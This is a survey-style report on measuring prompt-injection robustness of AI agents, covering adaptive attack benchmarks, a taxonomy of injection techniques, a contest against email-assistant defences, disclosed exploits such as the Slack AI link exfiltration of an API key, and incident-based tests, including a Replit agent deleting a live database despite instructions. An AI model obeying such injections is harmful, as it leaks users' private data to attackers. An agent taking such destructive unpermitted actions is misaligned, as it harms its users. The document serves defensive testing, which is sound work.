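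Adaptive tests are meant to estimate what a determined attacker could do, not how often anyone does it. Nasr and colleagues set aside the question of how hard each defence is to break. They argue that if an attacker can beat a defence with a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors, the defence is not secure in the way good cryptography is. This is a good reason to run adaptive tests, but a company deciding how much to spend still needs a separate estimate of how many determined attackers it faces.

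Some of the advantages also mattered less than one might expect. On one model, the search beat MELON 95% of the time with full details of how it worked, and 76% of the time with no information about it. The contestants did not know about the defences either. Successful searches also needed far fewer than 800 queries. The median was 13 on Gemini with no defence. An attacker could practise that many times on their own account with the same product, then send the victim only the version that worked.

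The number of attempts an attack needs is still useful to a defender. On Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of queries in successful searches from 13 to 46. If the operator reliably blocks an account after 20 suspicious inputs, that increase could stop many attackers, but not those who practise elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

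### Claude Haiku 5.5

By late 2026, at least one model was resisting adaptive attacks much better. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) ran four adaptive attackers on AgentDojo against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, with no extra defence, and against Qwen3.6-35B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

| Attacker | Attempts per scenario on Haiku | Scenarios broken, Haiku 5.5 | Scenarios broken, Qwen3.6-35B |
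|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard text | 1 | 4 of 97 (4.1%) | 10.4% |
| PIMiner | 50 to 200 | 5 of 97 (5.2%) | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 5 of 97 (5.2%) | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 30 | 4 of 57 (7.0%) | 62.2% |
| AutoPI | 601 | 6 of 97 (6.2%) | 68.2% |

No attacker broke more than 6 of the 97 scenarios (6.2%). AutoDojo's percentages are not directly comparable with the others because it skips AgentDojo's hardest group of scenarios. AutoPI broke 6 of the 57 scenarios AutoDojo ran.

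The static test understated the difference between the two models. With the standard text alone, Qwen looks about two and a half times as easy to attack as Haiku. With Climbing the Hill, which Yin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, it is about 16 times as easy. Adaptation helped greatly against Qwen, but against Haiku it added at most two scenarios to the four where the standard text had already worked.

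The attackers had so few successes on Haiku that their ranking there means very little. Six out of 97 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 13%. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their numbers are not an upper limit on what other attackers could achieve. AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write its injections, and a stronger model might write better ones. Readers also can't tell from a low success rate which techniques the attackers tried.

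This test used four programs and no human attackers. In the 2025 contest, people broke every scenario that the automated search had missed, so a similar contest on Haiku 5.5 would be a much harder test.

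## Measuring which attack techniques a test leaves out

An attacker who used one trick in every scenario and one who used thirty could both report a success rate of 5%, so the rate doesn't show which techniques a test left out. Finding those requires a list of the techniques it could have included. Damianakis and Psounis published such a list for prompt injection, called PIAtlas, in October 2026.

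A tester with a list of attack techniques can calculate technique coverage, the share of those techniques that a test tries, or that a red team makes work at least once. Low coverage reveals one part of the knowledge gap, the techniques that somebody has described but the tester has not tried. Coverage does not account for techniques that nobody has described.

### Six ways to build an injection

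Many lists of attacks already existed, but their categories mixed different things, such as where the attacker plants the text, what he wants and how he found wording that works. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 44 earlier schemes with a total of 1,488 categories, and 709 of those categories had nothing to do with how the text is built.

PIAtlas covers only how an attack's text is built. Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to send some meeting notes to an outside address. Damianakis and Psounis found six things the attacker could change in the text, while keeping that request the same, to make the model more likely to obey. They made each one a class.

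| Class | What the attacker changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions, or presenting the demand as a step in the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Imitating the format of a system message, a tool's output or an earlier part of the conversation |
| Obfuscation | How easily a checker can read the text | Encoding it, translating it or splitting it into pieces |
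| Social engineering | The reason to obey | Claiming authority, urgency or a good cause |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Giving the model a role to play, or calling everything a simulation |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | Fixing how the answer starts, or forbidding a refusal |

One text can belong to several classes. A message that claims in ordinary prose to come from the user's boss is social engineering. If the attacker formats it like a system message, it is also structural spoofing. The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

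Damianakis and Psounis call their count of six classes a working approximation. None of the 1,488 older categories needed a seventh class, which is encouraging, although they sorted the categories themselves. They also say that someone could reasonably merge social engineering with scenario framing. A test that covers the first four classes in the table would then cover four out of five instead of four out of six. They will add a class only after an attack of the new kind has appeared in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, so the list will always lag behind attackers who keep their methods private.

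To compare tests, researchers merged twenty public datasets. Nearly half of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates, and removing them left 444,498 attack instructions. Most of these come from games and competitions, where most entries fail. In the two competitions that published results, only about 2% of the distinct entries worked.

Only 8,663 of the records have PIAtlas labels. Of these, 4,663 are templates from thirteen benchmarks, and the other 4,000 come from a competition called LLMail-Inject. A template is the reusable part of an attack, without the specific request. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. One of the two researchers then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's labels. He agreed with the model on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes, but the two gave identical sets of techniques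 for only 56% of the records. The labels are therefore good enough to compare classes but much less reliable for single techniques.

### What the benchmarks contain

Researchers often test defences for AI agents on AgentDojo, ASB, InjecAgent or AgentDyn. Damianakis and Psounis counted a class of attack technique as present if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates used it. By this rule, ASB and InjecAgent each cover two classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn each cover four. None of the four has a template that uses scenario framing.

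Even these counts overstate coverage. For example, AgentDojo is counted as covering obfuscation because 3 of its 36 templates use it. The only two sources that cover all six classes with genuine injections are small, with 154 and 20 templates.

AgentDojo's own templates don't include role-play or demands that the model not refuse, so stopping all of them doesn't show how a defence handles either technique. Its developers may have trained the model on such attacks, but the score isn't evidence that they did. Adaptive attackers write their own texts, so they can use techniques that a benchmark's templates leave out, though they don't necessarily do so.

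### Attacks written against live defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what people write when they are trying to get past a defence. It describes a public contest built around a simulated email assistant. Contestants wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. A contestant won if the assistant found the email, no defence flagged it, and the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, that message had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email.

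The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. In total, 839 people made 461,640 attempts and produced 208,095 different texts. They faced four defences, sometimes separately and sometimes all at once:

- Spotlighting, which marks off outside text.
- A commercial text filter made by Microsoft, where several of the organisers worked.
- A language model acting as a judge of each email.
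- TaskTracker, which looks inside the model for signs that reading the emails has changed its task.

Contestants knew how each defence worked and learned after every attempt which steps had succeeded. They could not see the assistant's reply, its instructions or the exact name of the tool that sent emails. The contest did not penalize failed attempts.

Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the first phase succeeded. Attackers had to trade off getting past the filters against getting the model to obey. About 19% of the emails that a defence caught had made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 4% of those that went unnoticed. The text filter was the weakest detector. Teams that beat it needed 89 attempts on average before their first success, compared with 506 for teams that beat the judge. For the second phase, the organisers strengthened every defence and blocked rewordings of earlier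 attacks, and nobody beat the combined defences on the stronger of the two models.

Damianakis and Psounis compared first-phase attacks with the benchmark templates. The last column shows the contest figures adjusted using the records the researcher labelled himself.

| Class | Benchmark templates | Contest attacks | Contest attacks, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
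| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% | 63% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | 59% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% | 5% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% | 13% |

They conclude that people who face a live defence prefer the classes that benchmarks neglect. This is hard to dispute for obfuscation, since attackers have an obvious reason to disguise emails that a filter will read. The other differences depend partly on which benchmarks were compared. ASB supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, but these are only five wordings, each repeated with 400 tool names. Without ASB, social engineering rises from 29% to about 52% of the benchmark templates, which removes most of the difference from the contest. Obfuscation rises only to about 9%, and structural spoofing falls slightly, to about 32%.

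The contest sample has its own bias towards attacks that worked on the model. Damianakis and Psounis drew it at random from a larger pool, which includes every entry marked as having triggered the email tool but only some of the others. Contestants also sent many variants of their own best ideas, so the 4,000 texts represent far fewer than 4,000 independent choices.

Unlike criminals, the contestants also had a cash prize, detailed feedback and no reason to fear getting caught. The people in Cisco Talos's logs mostly just claimed to have permission, but they were talking directly to a chatbot, with no email filter to get past. The contest is better evidence of what attackers could turn to when a filter stops simple attacks than of what most of them do now.

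Attacks from the contest also worked on models that had looked safe. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed some of them, unchanged, on models that had not been part of the contest. Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection, had failed less than 5% of the time on existing benchmarks but failed 32% of the time against the replayed attacks. The failure rate of GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, rose from at most 0.2% on agent benchmarks to 22.8%. The tasks differed as well as the attacks, so these increases can't be attributed to the attacks' wording alone.

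### The weakest class

A system is only as robust as its resistance to the class that works best against it, because the attacker can choose that class. Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. Let C be all the classes and S the ones that a test includes. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the system survives the best possible attacker who may use only class c. Then:

min over c in S of R_c ≥ min over c in C of R_c

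The left side is the system's lowest score on the attack classes in the test, and the right side is its lowest score on all attack classes. The lowest score on some classes can't be below the lowest score on all of them, so leaving out classes can make a system look more robust than it is but never less. The two sides are equal only if the test includes a class on which the system scores lowest.

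In an invented example, a system survives 90% of scenarios against instruction manipulation, 70% against structural spoofing, 85% against obfuscation, 80% against social engineering, 40% against scenario framing and 75% against output coercion. A test with only the first four classes, which are AgentDojo's, would find a worst case of 70%, when the true figure is 40%. Adding output coercion to the test would leave the result at 70%, but adding scenario framing would lower it to 40%.

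Even 40% is too high if the attacker can use a different class in each scenario. In this example, structural spoofing breaks 30 of the 100 scenarios and scenario framing breaks 60. If no scenario is in both groups, an attacker who can use both classes breaks 90 scenarios and leaves only 10 unbroken.

The inequality holds for the worst class but not for an average. Adding a class of attacks that rarely works lowers the average attack success rate, so the system looks safer even though it hasn't changed. This is a good reason to report results for each class separately, as Damianakis and Psounis recommend.

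Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides a real example. Gemini 3.8 Flash survived in 60% of scenarios against a general adaptive attacker that made 150 attempts at each. It survived in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker could use only turn injection, a kind of structural spoofing that fakes part of the conversation.

This case differs slightly from the one the inequality describes, because the general attacker could use turn injection. If it had done so every time, it would have done as well as the restricted attacker, but its search put too little effort into that technique. A tester who relies on an automated search to find the best technique can therefore overstate robustness by 24 percentage points, even without excluding any technique.

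A higher success rate can also come with lower coverage. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another automated attacker. When it concentrated on what had already worked, it succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only looked for new approaches, it succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81. In the same tests, the ranking of defences depended on the measure used. PIGuard lowered the success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities (18.8% against 12.5%). None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

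### Trying every listed technique

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to work through their list. In each scenario, it first tries AgentDojo's standard text. A language model then reads the description of one sub-technique at a time and writes a short line that uses it, fitted to the user's task and the document where the line will appear. There are 132 descriptions, including one for a technique that had no sub-techniques. If every line fails, a second model acting as judge works out why each one failed (for instance, the assistant may have treated it as mere data), and the first model gets up to three more tries with each sub-technique. The program stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

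The table shows coverage alongside the success rates on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. Coverage counts the techniques that appear in at least one successful injection. The success rates compare methods at roughly equal compute, but the competing methods' coverage comes from longer runs, which favours those methods.

| Attacker | Techniques covered, of 34 | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard text | 5 | 10.4% |
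| AutoPI, whole list | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refining the standard text only | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 62.2%, without the hardest group |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's search of the whole list, but it used much the same attack each time. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of some authority, and 95% included an argument that the model had an obligation to comply. Climbing the Hill is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants to know whether the model can be broken, but a developer who fixed the weakness it found would still have little idea which other attacks work.

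AutoPI has the same tradeoff when it skips the list and only refines AgentDojo's standard text. It succeeds in many more scenarios that way, but 99% of its successful attacks keep a technique from that text.

The three techniques that never worked for AutoPI were splitting the instruction into pieces, rewording it and appealing to the model's emotions. Each worked for at least one rival program, so together the four programs used all 34 techniques in successful attacks on this model. A test that left out any of them would have missed a technique that can be part of a working injection.

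A technique gets credit whenever it appears in a text that worked, even if the text would have worked without it. AgentDojo's standard text is a single template, yet five techniques get credit for its success. To learn which of the five matter, a tester would have to remove them one at a time.

The comparison may also be circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list that its developers use to score them. To guard against this, they had three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's texts with the attackers' names withheld, and counted a technique only if at least two runs found it. When they compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead shrank, with about 23 techniques against 20 for PIMiner and 17 for Climbing the Hill.

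They also measured, without using the list, how much the texts differed from one another. AutoPI and PIMiner scored about the same on one version of this measure, and PIMiner scored higher on another. AutoPI scored higher on both when they left out the scenarios that the standard text already breaks.

On a second benchmark, with only eight successes from each attacker, PIMiner covered about 17 techniques and AutoPI about 9. PIMiner uses around five techniques in each text, while AutoPI uses fewer than two, so PIMiner's count rises faster when there are few successes. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, every attacker had too few successes for a useful comparison. AutoPI probably does search more widely than its rivals, but the gap between 31 and 22 overstates the difference.

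### Thirteen disclosed attacks

How often a class of attack appears in these datasets depends on what benchmark builders and contestants chose to write. A rare class could still do the most damage, so Damianakis and Psounis also examined thirteen attacks on real products, disclosed between 2024 and 2026.

None of the thirteen attacks used more than three classes of technique. All of them used instruction manipulation, and five used structural spoofing. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion appeared in two each, and obfuscation in one, or two if we count a documented variant. The Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit used two classes. The filter missed its email because the text addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The email also gave Copilot a compliance reason for not mentioning it.

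This is weak evidence that testers can do without some of the six classes, because the sample is small and comes from security researchers looking for publishable flaws, mostly in assistants connected to other tools. These researchers had no reason to add a fourth class once two had worked. The classes also varied from case to case, so a test limited to instruction manipulation and structural spoofing would have missed part of the attack in six of the thirteen cases.

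Much of the ingenuity in these attacks went into getting the text to the model and getting the data out, both of which PIAtlas leaves out on purpose. Several attackers hid plain instructions in comments that a web page or code repository doesn't display to people. An attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat sent out stolen data one character at a time through image addresses. A company could test all 34 techniques in the body of an ordinary email, find that its assistant resists every one, and still not know how the assistant would respond to a plain instruction in a hidden comment.

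## Collecting records of attacks and building tests from them

PIAtlas covers only the wording of an injection. To test a whole product, a defender also has to know how attackers get text to a model, what they do once the model follows the injected instructions, and which of these attacks people have carried out in practice. Several public collections contain some of this information.

### Catalogues of methods, harms and flaws

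The main catalogue of attackers' methods is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Both describe attacks in terms of tactics and techniques. A tactic is an intermediate aim, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a method of achieving it. ATLAS has 16 tactics. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security staff, 14 come from ATT&CK and only two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

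ATLAS also contains case studies, which break an attack into steps and name the technique behind each one. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and by May 2026 it had about 101 and 57. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit much of the recent expansion to a joint project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The growth therefore reflects the work put into the catalogue and is not evidence of a rise in attacks.

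MITRE now labels each technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Readers need these labels because the catalogue mixes researchers' work with attackers' work. Many of the case studies are demonstrations, although CyberDefenders describes them as real attacks on real systems. Of the seven case studies numbered 35 to 41, six describe what researchers did and the seventh is largely about what an attacker could do, so a company that tested itself against all seven would mostly be testing against researchers' methods.

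*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reviews the other main collections. The AI Incident Database is much larger than ATLAS, with 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026. It covers any alleged harm or near-harm involving AI, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian or a face recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. Almost every entry gives the date, the organisation that used the system and the people it harmed. The fields for an attacker's intent and the cause of the failure are optional, and contributors usually leave them empty, so readers often can't find out how an attack worked.

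The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses instead of incidents. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports, two of them from 2025. With so few entries, defenders can infer almost nothing from a flaw's absence. Some entries also don't involve attackers. For example, one report describes a model whose judgment of a neutral sentence about a film changes with the country named in it.

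Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable of these sources. They think less of the public datasets of prompt injections, and cite an evaluation by HiddenLayer that recommended four datasets, advised caution with two and did not recommend five. One of the five has 602,000 entries but no labels, and another probably came from a single person.

The collections are also hard to combine. Damianakis and Psounis found that the categories used by NIST, ATLAS and OWASP have little in common beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. A defender who finds an attack in one list can't easily check whether another list already includes it under a different name.

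### Signs of an attack on a model

Security teams warn each other about attacks by exchanging indicators of compromise, which are signs that an attacker may have got into a system. A typical indicator is the hash of a malicious file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Anyone who finds a file with the same hash knows it is the same malicious file.

Defenders can recognize some attacks on AI by recording the hashes of malicious files. Krawczyk and colleagues list hashes of malicious model files from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. But changing a single byte of a file gives it a different hash, so they suggest also using similarity hashes, which give similar files similar codes. A defender can then compare two files by counting the places where their codes differ. They also propose new indicators for AI, including suspicious changes to a model's weights, odd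 patterns in training data and altered training scripts. They leave testing whether these indicators would catch real attacks to future work.

A prompt injection may leave no file, and the attacker can reword it, so the defender has to look for signs in the system's behaviour. CyberDefenders suggests logging queries to catch people copying a model, watching for a sudden rise in low-confidence answers, and checking which tools an assistant uses. Any of these signs can have an innocent cause, as most of the low-confidence pages did in Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing study.

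### Decoys, providers and outside researchers

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) presents a honeypot that imitates Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama has no password protection by default, and a search engine for internet-connected devices lists nearly 20,000 copies that anyone can reach.

Researchers ran four decoys for 84 days in the summer of 2026, two on a commercial cloud service and two on a university network. The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most of the interactions were automated attempts to find servers and list their models, but some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners, exploit software flaws or inject prompts.

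The total number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because a single address sent 63,690 requests, about 22% of the total, while the typical address sent two or three. About 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so a company with a single decoy would have missed many visitors.

The simpler version of these decoys returned fixed answers, and the better one could also repeat a phrase or do basic arithmetic, but neither ran a language model. Elzer and colleagues added delays to imitate a real model's speed, but an attacker who asks for anything difficult will soon realise that something is wrong. The records therefore reveal much more about how attackers begin than about how they would manipulate a working assistant. Automated attackers may also learn to avoid decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one hacking agent recognised well-known honeypots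 97% of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% of the time without them.

Model providers have a better view of conversations, including requests that a model refused. They publish some of their findings in abuse reports, such as those by Google Threat Intelligence Group, but outsiders usually can't examine the underlying conversations or find out which cases the provider left out.

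Outside researchers supply the most detailed accounts of how to defeat a particular product, because they have to convince its maker that the flaw exists. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, described a web page that got Anthropic's Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. The page showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. An ordinary web archive would have saved a harmless page, so a search like Google's would have missed the attack.

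Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid no reward because, it said, its staff had already found it. If so, only one group of defenders knew about the flaw until the outsiders' report made it public.

### A test built from the Slack AI leak

In a threat-informed evaluation, a team chooses and weights its attacks based on evidence of what attackers do. A weakness disclosed in Slack AI in 2024 shows how this works. Slack AI answers questions by searching a workplace's messages, including those in the user's private channels and in every public channel, even ones the user has never joined.

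PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack by someone with an account in a Slack workspace, who creates a public channel and posts an instruction in it. Another user there later asks Slack AI for an API key, a kind of password for software, that they keep in a private channel. The assistant retrieves both the key and the attacker's instruction, and follows the instruction by displaying an error message with a link. The link's address contains the key, so clicking on it sends the key to the attacker, who has never had access to the private channel.

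A company with a similar assistant would first profile its likely attackers, such as a dishonest employee or a criminal with a stolen login. Both can post in public channels but can't read private ones or inspect the model. Slack AI also began to search uploaded files on 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor first reported the flaw. An outsider without an account might then get an instruction in through a document that an employee downloads and uploads to Slack. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change and did not try this attack, but thought it very likely to work.

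The team then maps the attack to a catalogue. MITRE divides the Slack case into eight steps, and the testers can check something different at each one.

| What happens | ATLAS tactic | What the testers check |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes a message that the assistant will find and an instruction for it to obey (two steps) | Resource development | Nothing, because the company can't see this |
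| The attacker gets into the workspace and posts in public channels (two steps) | Initial access, AI model access | Whether anyone notices a suspicious account |
| The assistant adds the message to the material it searches | Persistence | Whether it searches channels the user has not joined |
| The victim's question brings up the message, and the assistant obeys it | Execution | How often the model obeys, and whether a filter objects |
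| The assistant retrieves the victim's key | Credential access | Whether the software keeps keys out of answers |
| The answer contains a link that carries the key | Exfiltration | Whether the software blocks links to unknown sites |

The criminal's stolen login is a familiar problem, so the team would take that part of the test from ATT&CK. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends combining the two catalogues so that the exercise covers the whole attack.

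Next the team decides how much weight to give each test. Suppose it expects 70% of attempts to come from an account inside the workspace, 20% to come through uploaded files, and 10% to use a variant that PromptArmor also demonstrated, in which the assistant shows the user a phishing link. If these attacks succeed 5%, 30% and 40% of the time, the expected success rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.1 × 40% = 13.5%, compared with 25% if the tests were weighted equally.

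Public records are too sparse to give exact weights, so the team should check whether its decision depends on them. Uploaded files contribute the most to the total, at 6 percentage points. If the team has swapped the first two weights by mistake, files contribute 21 points and are still the first thing to fix. The team should also keep the phishing link's 40% in mind, because attackers who discover that it works best may switch to it.

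To reproduce the attack, testers put a fake key in a private channel, post a harmless version of the instruction, and point the link to a server they control. A test user then asks ordinary questions. The testers repeat this many times, because a model may obey the instruction only some of the time. They also ask the same questions without the planted message, to check whether the assistant leaks the key anyway.

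A single pass or fail would not show which defence stopped the attack. Suppose the model obeys in 20% of trials and the link filter misses one in ten of the resulting links, so the key leaks in 2% of trials. If an attacker finds a link that the filter always allows, the leak rate rises to 20%. The company can see this risk only if it recorded the two results separately.

The record should also note whether anyone could have traced the leak. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the assistant cited the victim's private channel as its source and did not mention the attacker's message. Salesforce, which owns Slack, told SC Media that it had fixed the problem and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data (*Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*). That is mildly reassuring, but the attack would have left victims little evidence to find.

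Finally, the team updates the test when attackers' methods or the product change. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that the project has written its first scripts to emulate attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Users can run the scripts against different models. A company may need a new test after a product change, such as the switch to searching files, even if attackers have learned nothing new.

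### Tests built from incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) is the largest recent attempt to turn reports into tests. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 reports of AI agents that had caused harm or been exploited, then used other AI agents to check the reports and rebuild many of the incidents offline.

When Wang and colleagues checked the reports, they corrected 76 records and found that two contradicted their own sources. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. A test built from that headline would have covered an attack or accident that never happened.

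For each incident, Wang and colleagues built one version with the supposed cause and a control version without it. In July 2025, for example, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database, even though the customer had told it not to change anything without permission. According to the incident report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live website. Wang and colleagues therefore built two copies of a project. Running the software's routine tests affected the live database in the first copy, while the tests in the second used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the first copy and in none of the 15 sessions with the second, which supports the report's explanation.

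They made 108 such replications, at an average cost of $3.28 each, and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. A developer can rerun the whole set on a new model for $0.54 to $47.

Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone in the real world, 62 involved no attacker. The agents were doing what their users had asked and missed an ordinary hazard. For all five models, these accidents also caused more harm in the replications than prompt injections did. A company that tested its agent only with an injection benchmark would not find these failures.

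Still, 10 out of 72 probably understates the share of real incidents that involve attackers, because a deleted database is much easier to notice than a planted instruction. Tests built from incident reports have the same bias, even if the testers check each report carefully.

Abdelnabi and colleagues' replay of attacks from their email contest provides some further evidence that tests based on real people's attacks find weaknesses that standard tests miss. But neither project compared threat-informed and generic tests on the same system with the same budget, which is needed to settle the question. Benchmarks that keep up with attackers are also at an early stage. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which came out of a workshop on AI agents in computer security, lists them among the work still to be done.

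### Preparing for past attacks

An obvious objection to these tests is that they prepare a company for attacks that have already happened. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and for weak coverage of AI agents and of attacks that use images or sound. Cisco was presenting its own framework, and MITRE has since added many techniques for attacking agents. But the criticism about relying on documented attacks applies to any collection of records.

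A defence may also pass a test built from an old attack only because it recognises that attack. Wang and colleagues found that defences which match the text of an agent's action still let some harm through after the attacker rephrased the attack.

However, old attacks recur. By 2025 Willison had seen a dozen products with the pattern behind the Slack leak, in which an attacker's instruction makes an assistant put private data into a link. The Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit was a more elaborate version. A company that had checked whether its assistant could ever send private data to an unknown address would have been much better prepared for that exploit than one that had only blocked PromptArmor's exact wording, which would not have helped.

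It makes sense to build tests around the steps of an attack and to vary the wording. Records also help set priorities, because a company whose assistant still fails to stop a two-year-old attack should probably fix that before looking for exotic ones. The company also needs an open-ended search for new attacks, since some won't be in the records.

### Why defenders share so little

Better records would require companies to share more, and they have several reasons not to. An attack on an assistant is usually found among somebody's emails, messages or files, so sharing the full conversation may expose users' private information. An account of what went wrong may help customers sue. Many companies also fear for their reputation, as HiddenLayer's survey found. A detailed description of the attack could also help other attackers.

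In October 2024 MITRE began a scheme meant to reduce these risks, in which anyone can report an incident through its public website. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), organisations that contribute can join a group that receives protected, anonymised data about other members' incidents. Access to this data rewards organisations for reporting, which a public database doesn't do.

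The records use STIX, a standard format that security software can already read. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), by CTID, the MITRE centre that developed the scheme, says useful records would cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. CTID planned to speed up sharing and produce reproducible vulnerability reports in 2025.

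Anonymizing the record of an attack can make the attack harder to reproduce. The Slack attack depended on a planted message that matched the victim's question and on a search that included channels the victim had never joined. If a company removed the product's name, the message and the question to protect those involved, other defenders would learn only that an assistant had leaked a key. Public summaries can also omit important details. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) mentions prompt injection and the patch but leaves out the public channel and the link, which are the details a tester needs most.

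Some laws require disclosure, mainly after serious harm. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. A California law in effect since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law was written to collect failed attacks or flaws like Slack's, which researchers found before any known harm, although such cases are often the most useful for designing tests.

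### Whether to publish attack methods

PromptArmor published its attack within six days of first telling Slack, whereas security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw. PromptArmor argued that the new file search had made the problem much more serious and that users needed to know so they could turn the feature off. Slack had also replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that letting members search public channels was "intended behavior". That was true of the search, but it did not address the attack, in which a public message could make the assistant reveal private ones.

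The case against publishing is that attackers read research too. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques includes searching for published work on AI weaknesses and obtaining ready-made attack programs. It labels the search "demonstrated", meaning that MITRE has not yet tied it to a real incident. The danger is clearer for ordinary software flaws. Zenity Labs found that attackers may exploit these within a day, before many companies can install a fix.

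The evidence that attackers copy published methods is weaker for prompt injection, because Google's search of the web found little use of published data-theft methods. However, that search would have missed pages that hide their instructions from ordinary visitors.

Publishing an attack helps both attackers and other defenders because the same weakness appears in many products. Slack's patch protected Slack's customers, but the makers of similar assistants could test for the flaw only if they knew how it worked. A researcher can reduce the risk by telling those companies first, or by describing the steps without the exact wording. The wording is less useful to defenders, who should vary it anyway, than to unskilled attackers, who want something to copy. ATLAS nevertheless prints the text of the Slack attack in full. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect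 Prompt Injection*, hides the text until the reader asks for it and disables the link.

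## Red-teaming by people and by automated systems

Records of past attacks can't help a company with an attack that nobody has carried out yet, or with a product it hasn't released. A red team can attack the product before its release. It can also log its failed attempts, which incident databases rarely contain, and use them to calculate how often an attack succeeds. For example, two successes in 500 attempts is a success rate of 0.4%.

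A red team's success rate may be higher or lower than that of real attackers. The weaknesses a red team finds depend on what its members think to look for or, if it is automated, on what its designers reward it for finding.

### Expert teams

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which was formed in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

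A red team starts with the harm a product could do and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. A model that summarises patient records therefore gets more attention than the same model in a creative-writing assistant. The team also considers what the model can do. A small model may not understand base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, so hiding instructions in base64 would probably waste the testers' time.

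Many of the attacks that worked were simple. One model that accepts images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image. In another operation, the team used injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of a system's internal functions. It then planted another injection that made the system write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. People wrote all these injections by hand.

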